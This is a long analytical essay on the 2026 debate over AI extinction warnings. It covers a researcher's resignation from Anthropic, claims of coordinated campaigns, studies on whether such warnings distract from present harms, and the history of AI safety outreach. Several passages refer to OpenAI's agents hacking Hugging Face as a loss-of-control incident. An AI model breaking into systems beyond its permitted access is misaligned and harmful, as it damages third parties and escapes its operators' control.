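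AI companies can use the fear of extinction even though they didn't invent it. Coxon says that Anthropic's leaders expect nobody else to act responsibly and conclude that they must build the technology themselves. People who reason this way may be completely sincere, but their reasoning is also a strong argument for investing in Anthropic.

A second version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which companies use fear to obtain rules that suit them. Strict licensing, for example, would cost a large laboratory little but might ruin a small competitor. According to Hindustan Times, enthusiasts for fast AI development see Coxon's exit as part of a plot to bring in global regulation that favours the biggest companies. The evidence is mixed. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes a Reuters assessment that the largest AI companies want less regulation around the world,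 "or to shape the rules as they are written". Only the second of those aims fits the capture theory well. And although Amodei has called for a slowdown, Anthropic refused to submit one of its latest models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. The charge seems plausible for particular proposals, and can be tested by asking who would bear the cost of each one, but it doesn't explain well why Hinton or Russell is worried.

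The third version of the charge is that the warnings are part of a coordinated campaign, and critics have some evidence for it. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that also funds AI safety work, and that three well-known advocates reposted his announcement within 15 minutes. When Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, he said "Not at all". The news site Pirate Wires then obtained an email, dated the day after his post, in which the communications firm DEY. tried to book him an interview. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that the firm had already arranged interviews for Nate Soares to coincide with the announcement. Coxon did acknowledge asking about ten people in a group chat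 to spread the post.

RedState and Townhall are partisan, but if the Pirate Wires report is right, Coxon's answer to Fox was at best very incomplete. Even so, organised promotion is not the same as a hoax. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) accuses an ideological network of manipulating the media but still thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* lists both Yudkowsky and the sceptic Timnit Gebru as clients of DEY., so DEY. does not serve only one side of the argument.

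Safety groups do campaign, often openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or tech tips learned how to cover rogue AI. Their opponents campaign too. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter, emailed loaded questions to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. An investigator concluded that AI had probably written the email, and linked the news site to a public relations firm. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that the site's ownership appears to trace back to OpenAI. PauseAI was itself a target, so its account deserves some caution. But if it is correct, somebody connected to a leading AI company was paying to discredit the same warnings that the company is said to use as advertising.

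### When does a motive matter?

Townhall concedes that nothing it found necessarily disproves what Coxon said. But ignoring motives altogether would be silly, and we can work out how much they should count with a small calculation.

Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. An independent researcher would warn you with probability 0.8 if it were dangerous and 0.2 if it weren't. Her warning is four times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it multiplies the odds by four and raises your estimate to 50 per cent. A salesman who profits from alarm would warn you with probability 0.9 either way, so his warning leaves your estimate at 20 per cent. An employee who will lose money by speaking would warn you with probability 0.3 if the model were dangerous but only 0.03 if it weren't. That warning multiplies the odds by ten and raises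 your estimate from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent.

The salesman's motive makes his warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the model any safer, so the risk has to be judged on other evidence. The same is true of reassurance from someone who sells the chips, such as Huang. Coxon is closer to the employee than to the salesman, since RedState reports that he left before his Anthropic shares vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI.

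Coordination also matters because it can make agreement weaker evidence. Ten researchers who reach the same conclusion separately provide strong evidence for it, but ten friends in a group chat who repeat one post add little to it. Anyone impressed by how many people spoke out in September 2026 should therefore care how many had reached their view independently.

How much this matters depends on what the speaker asks people to take on trust. People can check Russell's arithmetic about the coffee robot without trusting him. To judge Hubinger's estimate, an outsider has to rely almost entirely on his honesty and record. Coxon's reports of private conversations also require trust, and his answer to Fox is a fair reason to discount them somewhat. His main claim, that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, has better support, because Hubinger and another Anthropic employee, Samuel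 Marks, said the same under their own names while still working there.

### Who counts as an expert?

Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but in his Prospect essay, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he complains that journalists hardly questioned them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face hack, an answer any newspaper reader could have given. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts say such things. Ball replies that Hinton, the most distinguished of those experts, also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. He quotes a similar worry from the linguist Emily Bender, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

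Ball thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose work nobody else can understand, and that the industry's vocabulary has spread as well. An outside report that OpenAI commissioned on the Hugging Face hack described AI agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" running "workstreams". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that the report gave the company no corresponding role, such as a principal investigator with ethical duties. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, also finds that such language can obscure the decisions people make in building and using these systems.

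Ball and Bender have a point, since whether a pathogen could kill everyone is a question for biologists, and whether governments would react in time is one for people who study governments. But people inside the laboratories know some things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave. Ball's headline claim, that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, would also have to apply to reassuring insiders such as LeCun and Huang. It would apply to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind too, and Ball is equally scornful of his forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

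### What if the warnings are sincere and wrong?

Writing in AI as Normal Technology in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that warnings of extinction are sincere, mistaken and bad for AI safety. They complained that the public argument that autumn offered only two choices, that the risk was real and imminent or that the people announcing it were lying. Everybody seemed to assume that the people raising the alarm were geniuses, they wrote, and to disagree only about whether those geniuses were benevolent or evil. They also doubted that there was a coordinated plot. In their view, the safety community had been anxious for months and was eager to talk when a newsworthy event came along, which looked like planning from outside.

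Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of what the safety movement says. They argue that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes of any kind. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Voters seem to reward spending on relief more than on preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is even worse, because hardly anyone in the field models catastrophic failures. They consider Amodei's remark about agents taking over the entire internet somewhat hyperbolic but worth studying.

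Their remedy is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, whatever the cause. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to reorganise around AI. Protection depends on whether defenders gain more from a new capability than attackers do, and investment can shift that balance. They oppose "extraordinary" measures such as forbidding companies to release a model. The version of the essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that such bans restrict toolmakers instead of criminals, and deprive the public of useful tools because a few people might abuse them. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced to adopt the harsher measures anyway.

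This argument is strong for misuse but weaker for loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no criminal to pursue, and the toolmaker itself was responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan do take such events seriously. They spend more than 13,000 words on them in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), where they look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, had already objected to their original essay, arguing that calling some risks "speculative" doesn't justify giving them low priority. It also disputed that controlling AI systems would be enough without aligning them.

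Resilience would be worth paying for on either view, because a misaligned system would probably exploit the same insecure computers and poor disease surveillance as a human attacker. The two sides disagree about whether it would be enough. If a system could plan better than everyone trying to stop it, stronger defences might only delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a system, so their third view depends on whether they are right to reject part of the technical argument.

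### What might the warnings displace?

The distraction argument was already familiar in 2023, when the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Calling something a distraction assumes that it matters less than what it displaces. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace much of the quarrel over attention and money to that assumption. They argue that people who expect AI to escape control and people who consider that risk negligible will never agree on how much attention it deserves. Evidence can still show whether warnings of extinction have drawn attention or money away from present harms.

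Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from press articles as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

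Most of the effects fail at least one of those tests. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries where nobody warns of extinction. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. That is a reason to check the paper's reasoning, which mostly holds up. Its weak point is treating distraction as a single effect, when public concern, politicians' time and research money could each shift separately.

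In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe reduce the public's concern about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

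The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Throughout the third study, people rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. But in the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, with a *p*-value of 0.051.

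The third study, partly an attempt to repeat the first two, found a change of +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with them. The drop in the second study therefore looks like chance, although the designs differed slightly, since each person rated one statement of each type in the second study and all of the statements in the third.

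The experiments are limited because participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public in September 2026 had weeks of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, so someone could rate deepfakes as highly as before but stop reading about them, which the ratings wouldn't show. Hoes was suitably cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

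The experiments don't address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the agent hacks of summer 2026 got orders of magnitude fewer headlines than Coxon's prediction of extinction. The comparison does show that editors prefer covering extinction to covering computer security. But the hacks had failed to hold the public's attention before Coxon said anything, so he can't have drawn attention away from them. He also cited the Hugging Face hack on CNN, and probably told many viewers about it for the first time.

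Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show whether warnings of extinction take politicians' time away from present harms, but Swoboda and colleagues offer some examples. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. Present harms clearly stayed on the agenda. But California's legislators spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows what they would have done with that time otherwise. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 concentrated on existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues consider natural for an international meeting. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from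 more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. All these examples predate the autumn of 2026, when senators began to cite Coxon.

**Research money.** Bristow and colleagues report that researchers who study present harms see those who study extinction risk as better organised, better at recruiting students and better at placing sympathisers in influential positions. Some of those who study extinction risk dispute that there is any imbalance. Swoboda and colleagues reply that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding. Their funding has therefore not collapsed, but it might have grown faster without the competition. A donor who pays for alignment research might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics, in which case research on biased algorithms lost nothing. Inside an AI company the trade-off can be more direct, since engineers who spend a month removing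 biased material from training data can't spend that month on problems of control. The 2026 review of anthropomorphism cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction among individuals, but lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

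## Why did AI safety researchers put off speaking to the public, and what changed?

The people who believed AI could cause human extinction were slow to warn the public, which counts against the idea that their warnings were a sales pitch. In 2013 MIRI, one of the first organisations to work on the problem, deliberately cut back its public outreach, and for most of the next decade researchers in the field talked mainly to each other and to people in power. Researchers now give several reasons for this, not all of which appear in what they wrote at the time.

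### From conferences to mathematics

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and in its early years it did try to reach people. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its work as "research, education, and conferences". Its annual Singularity Summit introduced thousands of people to the subject.

Yudkowsky also argued his case directly to anyone who would listen. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, this attracted people who liked future technology but did not reason especially well, and their replies to ideas like the orthogonality thesis resembled free association. So he looked for a different audience by writing the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking, and then *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction. Their readers wanted to reason better, and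 he hoped they would be easier to talk to about AI later.

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit. A few months later, in its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. It doubted that more outreach would add much, and thought that two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, could do it with more prestige. Mathematics was cheap, at about $5,000 for a small workshop, and mathematicians could work on a well-defined problem without holding any view about the end of the world. Within hours of MIRI posting one draft result, the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on it. MIRI's plan for 2014 continued the cuts and left most public outreach to the university centres, the Future of Life Institute, Stuart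 Russell and the author James Barrat.

MIRI had some evidence that talking to outsiders didn't work, but it was weak. MIRI estimated that its staff gave talks to roughly 195 people in 2013, 50 of them at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The conference talks brought in donations, but MIRI saw no sign that the other talks had achieved anything beyond keeping in touch with existing supporters. However, those other talks reached only about 145 people. Even if one listener in 200 would go on to donate or do research, there would be about a 48 per cent chance (0.995^145) that nobody in a group of that size would.

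MIRI was also counting donors and researchers. It asked people who had begun to help how they first found its work, and the most common answer was the Harry Potter story. That measure makes sense for an organisation that needs staff and money, but it can't show whether a talk changed anyone's beliefs, or what an official who heard it might do ten years later.

### Which reasons did they give at the time?

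The reasons MIRI gave in 2013 for putting off public outreach were about where a small group could do the most good. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series on LessWrong, the web forum where many alignment researchers publish, had listed raising awareness as one of several possible strategies. Another was forming a team to build a "Friendly AI", MIRI's name at the time for an aligned one.

Another reason was the belief that a few builders would decide the outcome. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three outsiders to argue about MIRI's strategy, including Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was too big for a small hand-picked team and had to become an academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't picture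 everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI when, five years earlier, nobody had known how to build an ordinary one. If he was right, telling more people would not help much, because somebody careless would get there first. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it.

Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, also attended the meeting. He and Karnofsky thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety. Yudkowsky replied, "No, it is hard," according to MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014).

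MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) shows Yudkowsky's low opinion of institutions more clearly. He recalled the letter about nuclear chain reactions that the physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt before the Manhattan Project. Yudkowsky suspected that President Obama would never read such a letter from a modern Einstein. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that a richer society has more people and organisations free to deal with strange problems. Yudkowsky agreed that one would expect this, but wondered whether anyone could see evidence of it.

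Some people already feared that publicity could do harm. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early essay on LessWrong, suggested not popularising the idea of an arms race too openly, in case this sped up the race. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that complicated ideas lose their content when they spread through mass media. But MIRI did not mention lasting damage when it explained its cuts in 2013. Protecting the debate was therefore probably not the field's main reason for keeping quiet, at least in the early years.

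Commenters in a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, recalled two further reasons. They said that voters had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, and that the field had no policy to ask for. Both are plausible. In 2013 MIRI still treated the question of which interventions were most promising as a research topic, and it is hard to campaign without knowing what to campaign for. But MIRI did not give this as a reason for saying less.

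### Who spoke to the public anyway?

Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book about AI risk for general readers, came out in 2013. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and reached many more people than MIRI expected of an academic book. MIRI had planned to help promote it, but classed this as outreach to researchers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI scientists signed it. That same month, Tim Urban explained superintelligence on his popular blog Wait But Why. In 2016 Scott Alexander tested on his own readers whether essays of this kind persuade anybody.

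A commenter in the 2023 thread listed people whose choices seemed hard to improve on, even in retrospect. Rob Miles had been explaining alignment on YouTube since 2017, and the journalist Kelsey Piper had been writing for Vox since 2018. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk that another commenter credited with educating some United Nations officials. These were mostly individual projects that nobody seems to have coordinated. The person who started the thread had read LessWrong for at least ten years and was surprised by how much of this work had gone on elsewhere.

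### Was the field unprepared?

That person asked why nobody had prepared for the day when AI became news. There was no media training, no stock of answers to common objections, and no group of trained advocates waiting in Washington. The questioner did not think that researchers should have campaigned years before anyone cared, or left technical work to do it.

Most of the replies cited a shortage of people. Someone who had worked at FHI recalled that in about 2019 staff there expected a conflict between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased algorithms. They had ideas for preventing it, such as having each group attend the other's conferences and writing papers that explained one group's concerns in the other's language, but nobody had time. This person wrote that FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved an organisation, and that such a topic got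 about a fifth of one junior employee's working week.

This explains why the field did so little, but only partly why it was so small. The shortage of people was partly a result of the earlier decision, because an organisation that gives fewer talks and sells its conference will usually meet fewer potential recruits.

Another commenter, who had organised volunteers to build an introductory website called AI Safety Info, blamed the field's culture. The commenter said it had few doers compared with thinkers, and that the thinkers had so little faith in public discussion that they sometimes discouraged others from broad outreach. A 2022 competition for short arguments about AI risk, run by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, gives this some support. One of the organisers recalled that it was very controversial on LessWrong because it looked like political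 advocacy, and that the reaction put people off such work. The organiser also admitted that nearly all the entries were not very good, so the critics had a point about quality. Even in 2023, one commenter called each new person brought into the field "a liability", because clever or powerful newcomers could do massive damage by accident.

Others rejected the premise. By mid-2023 many leading AI scientists treated extinction as a legitimate concern, newspapers were covering it sympathetically, and the British government was spending millions on AI safety. This was soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded work on AI risk. One commenter thought twenty years of groundwork had obviously made this progress possible. Another was glad that LessWrong's regulars had not produced more material for the public, because they tend to get excited about exotic theories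 of decision-making and consciousness that make the basic case harder to defend.

The groundwork surely helped, because ChatGPT alone would not have made scientists willing to sign a statement. But getting attention doesn't show that researchers were ready to explain their field to the public. Myths that Muehlhauser had tried to correct in 2014 were still appearing in the press in 2026.

The last defence was that the delay is being judged in hindsight. AI could have developed in many other ways, and people could easily have prepared for the wrong one. In the early 2000s researchers often imagined a brilliant programmer building superintelligence in a basement, in which case the public would have heard about it too late for their opinion to matter. That is a fair excuse for not predicting ChatGPT, but a weaker one for having nothing ready, because people had already considered that public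 opinion might change suddenly. In the 2013 transcript, Yudkowsky describes a theory that nobody takes AI seriously yet, but that everyone will after a "watershed moment" when they agree that it is imminent. Amodei says he has proposed that theory himself.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, did act on a similar guess. He wrote in the thread that by 2022 he expected interest to rise sharply, partly because he thought Google would soon see AI as a threat to its search engine, and partly because well-connected people at a party had started to sound anxious. He gave up a substantial part of his technical work to write introductions to the subject, and held one finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4.

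Preparing earlier would not have cost very much either. One commenter thought that a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years before on five to ten accessible books about AI safety and other large risks. A million dollars could also have paid for 200 of MIRI's workshops, so in 2013 there was a trade-off, but by the late 2010s the field had donors who could have paid for both.

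### What did experts say afterwards?

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked, among other things, what mistakes the field had made. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports that six thought the field could communicate better with the wider world, eight called it too insular, and three said it had underestimated what public support and legislation could do. These are minimum figures, since McLean counted only people who raised a point themselves. He chose his interviewees partly for variety, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several of the criticisms were aimed at it.

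The interviewees who were unhappy with the field's communication wanted different things. Four thought some voices were too extreme or too strange. The examples were Yudkowsky's confidence in doom and the protests of the campaign group PauseAI. The computer scientist David Krueger thought that researchers were too timid, and that a phrase like "AI might take over" gets attention and expresses the concern clearly. Ben Cottier's view was closer to that of the questioner on LessWrong. He wished the field had prepared clear arguments and reasonable answers to objections before AI risk became mainstream.

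Jamie Bernardi and Holly Elmore also suggested motives that the 2013 strategy documents leave out. Bernardi blamed a lack of faith that societies can coordinate and a general mistrust of governments among rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong. Elmore thought technically minded people had persuaded themselves that the work they already enjoyed was the best way to save the world. She leads PauseAI's American branch, so she has a side in this argument, and it is easy to attribute a convenient motive to somebody else. But Yudkowsky's remark about Obama fits Bernardi's account.

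### What changed in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. People who had expected public interest to come eventually were surprised by how quickly it came. A researcher at an industry lab wrote in the LessWrong thread that they had assumed the field's demands would grow gradually as more people were convinced. Had they expected otherwise, they would have wanted some "huge asks" ready.

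MIRI's reversal was the most complete. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but that ChatGPT had changed what people were willing to discuss. The *April 2024 Newsletter*, its first since July 2022, named public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority. MIRI had become somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. Its communications strategy stated the objective as "Shut it Down" and maintained that nothing less would prevent extinction. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book for general readers.

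MIRI was still comparing the value of research with that of outreach, as it had in 2013, but it now rated research lower and outreach higher. Someone more optimistic about alignment, as many researchers are, could therefore accept everything MIRI says about the public mood and still prefer to do research.

Yudkowsky's prediction about the modern Einstein letter proved inaccurate. Within months of the 2023 letters, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and Britain hosted an international summit. Yudkowsky's pessimism about what governments would do next has been more accurate.

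Protest groups formed during the same period. PauseAI allows no illegal activity, but other activists have been more willing to consider civil disobedience. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India who went on hunger strike in 2025. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought an earlier one-day protest had been too easy to ignore. Protests stayed small, and Elmore said in 2024 that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

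### What had the insiders achieved?

The alternative to a public campaign, often called the inside game, is to seek influence through laboratories, officials and experts. This approach started earlier than public campaigning. Jason Matheny, who had once worked at FHI, co-chaired the task force behind the United States' AI strategy in 2016, founded a think tank in Washington in 2018, and later led the RAND Corporation. Someone who had worked in Washington for about 18 months wrote in the LessWrong thread that they knew ten to twenty people there who worked on AI policy full time, and had met about a hundred more. By this account, most had started before 2022. They tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10 per cent, well below the 30 per cent or more common on LessWrong, so they cared more about policies that would be useful even without a catastrophe. The same person credited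 Washington's AI specialists with policy successes on the supply of advanced chips to China.

Transformer credits the insiders with a respectable record. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to disclose more about their models. Britain's AI Security Institute hired skilled people from leading laboratories to test models, and other countries copied it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 required transparency and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Safety researchers at the laboratories persuaded their employers to give alignment work a significant share of computing power.

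Much of this proved easy to undo. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. Britain's institute can test a new model before release only if the company cooperates, as Anthropic's refusal showed. A president can cancel an executive order alone, but passing or repealing a law takes votes. That is a practical reason to want public support, though a later government could still repeal a popular law.

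The inside game also had drawbacks. Concern about safety helped motivate the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that these companies exist, since they compete to build the technology their founders feared. Daniel Filan remarked that if people worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong. Bernardi saw a benefit too, because OpenAI's wide release of ChatGPT gave the public and politicians some experience of AI, and by that argument did more to start the public debate than earlier warnings had.

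People who work at AI companies can lose their freedom to speak publicly. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked research before publication, mostly for how it would look. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Non-profit groups have more freedom but often share the same few donors, and sometimes the same friends and houses. Some of their researchers didn't publish in ordinary academic venues. When Krueger asked them why in 2023, one common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Skipping those venues saved time, but few outsiders had any reason to trust the results.

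By then the oldest reason for avoiding the public had become much weaker. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and a single donor, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The field is now large enough for some of its people to spend their time explaining it to the public.

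### The case for going public

If safety researchers say nothing, other people will explain AI to the public, some of them well funded. In August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support American candidates who favour rapid AI development. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned decades ago not to let industry set the narrative.

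The public has also been learning about AI from films for decades. In one LessWrong commenter's experience, almost everyone already thought it obvious that nobody should build a godlike machine, because they had seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. One proposal in the thread was to agree with them, on the grounds that Skynet, the hostile military computer in the Terminator films, would leave most people closer to the truth than long technical essays do. That might well win support quickly, but it would base the campaign on a picture of hateful machines and robot armies. A critic could then discredit that picture and appear to have refuted the argument about AI risk.

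Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, made the fullest case for a mass movement in 2025. Its report found that most advocacy on AI had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The group argued that movements suit a technology that develops quickly and unpredictably, because they can press companies and politicians on several concerns at once and demand the caution that the public already wants. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. This is good evidence that the public would be receptive to campaigns for regulation, but it doesn't show that people would vote or march over the issue, or that they are worried about extinction.

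Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thinks that the climate movement succeeded by combining very different tactics, from protests to shareholder activism, with the shared goal of slowing global warming. The people unhappy about AI include screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence, and Rogers wonders whether they could agree on a goal. PauseAI US tries to avoid this problem by accepting anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reasons. The policy writer Anton Leicht expects such a coalition to end up making misguided demands.

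Rogers also points to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab, drawing on its research, credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won changes in policy. The example is encouraging for campaigners, but insulation had few opponents, and no powerful industry was telling voters who resented the protesters that the whole problem was invented.

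Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers the example of the campaign against slavery. The abolitionists were few and opposed an industry that much of the economy depended on, but they won by lobbying Parliament while building popular support. It took them twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, to get the slave trade banned, and about thirty more to end slavery itself. At that speed, a campaign that began in 2023 would get its first law in 2043. That would be too late for people who expect superintelligence within a few years, so they have a reason to want faster methods or to keep relying on insiders.

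Another argument for outreach doesn't depend on whether it works. If AI might kill everyone, or even just transform everyone's life, the people affected have a right to a say in whether anybody builds it. Trazzi describes his task less as convincing the public than as telling people that they have a voice and can use it with their representatives. Richard Ngo, another of McLean's interviewees, also favoured informing the public openly, but as a way for the safety movement to gain legitimacy. He thought it had spent too much effort acquiring money, jobs and influence out of sight, and that outsiders understandably distrusted it. Huang or LeCun could accept the argument from the public's rights without believing in the risk, since those rights would include hearing their objections to the warning.

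Many insiders still held back, mostly because they feared that a popular movement would polarise AI risk as one had polarised climate change. They had not agreed on whether to speak publicly when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and the warnings reached a mass audience anyway.

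## How could outreach damage the wider debate?

Some insiders' fear of polarisation was part of a broader worry that clumsy persuasion could "poison" the debate for everyone who came later. People have proposed at least six ways this might happen. Some have much better evidence than others, and several depend on conditions that had already changed by 2026.

### What would count as damage?

An attempt at persuasion damages the debate if it does lasting harm to how other people judge or discuss the subject. A critic staying unconvinced doesn't count as damage, nor does brief ridicule that leaves people as willing to listen as before. To detect damage, a researcher would have to compare people who had seen the message with similar people who hadn't, and question both groups again months later. Damage would show up if those who had seen it were less willing to consider good arguments, trusted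 safety researchers less, or had split by party. Hoes and Gilardi questioned their participants straight after showing them the headlines, so even their large experiments couldn't have detected lasting damage.

National averages can hide a growing split between parties. Suppose 60 per cent of each of two equally large parties support a law on testing AI models. After a campaign, support is 90 per cent in one party and 30 per cent in the other. A national poll still shows 60 per cent, but a law that needs votes from both parties has become much harder to pass.

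"Poisoning the debate" is easy to confuse with "poisoning the well", the fallacy of discrediting a speaker in advance so that nobody weighs what they say. Examples are telling an audience, before Coxon speaks, that people with his connections always lie, or announcing that nothing Huang says about risk deserves a hearing because he sells chips. People poison the well deliberately, to harm an opponent, whereas those who damage a debate usually do it by accident and harm their own cause. But careless outreach can give material to someone who wants to poison the well.

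### Ideas lose detail as they spread

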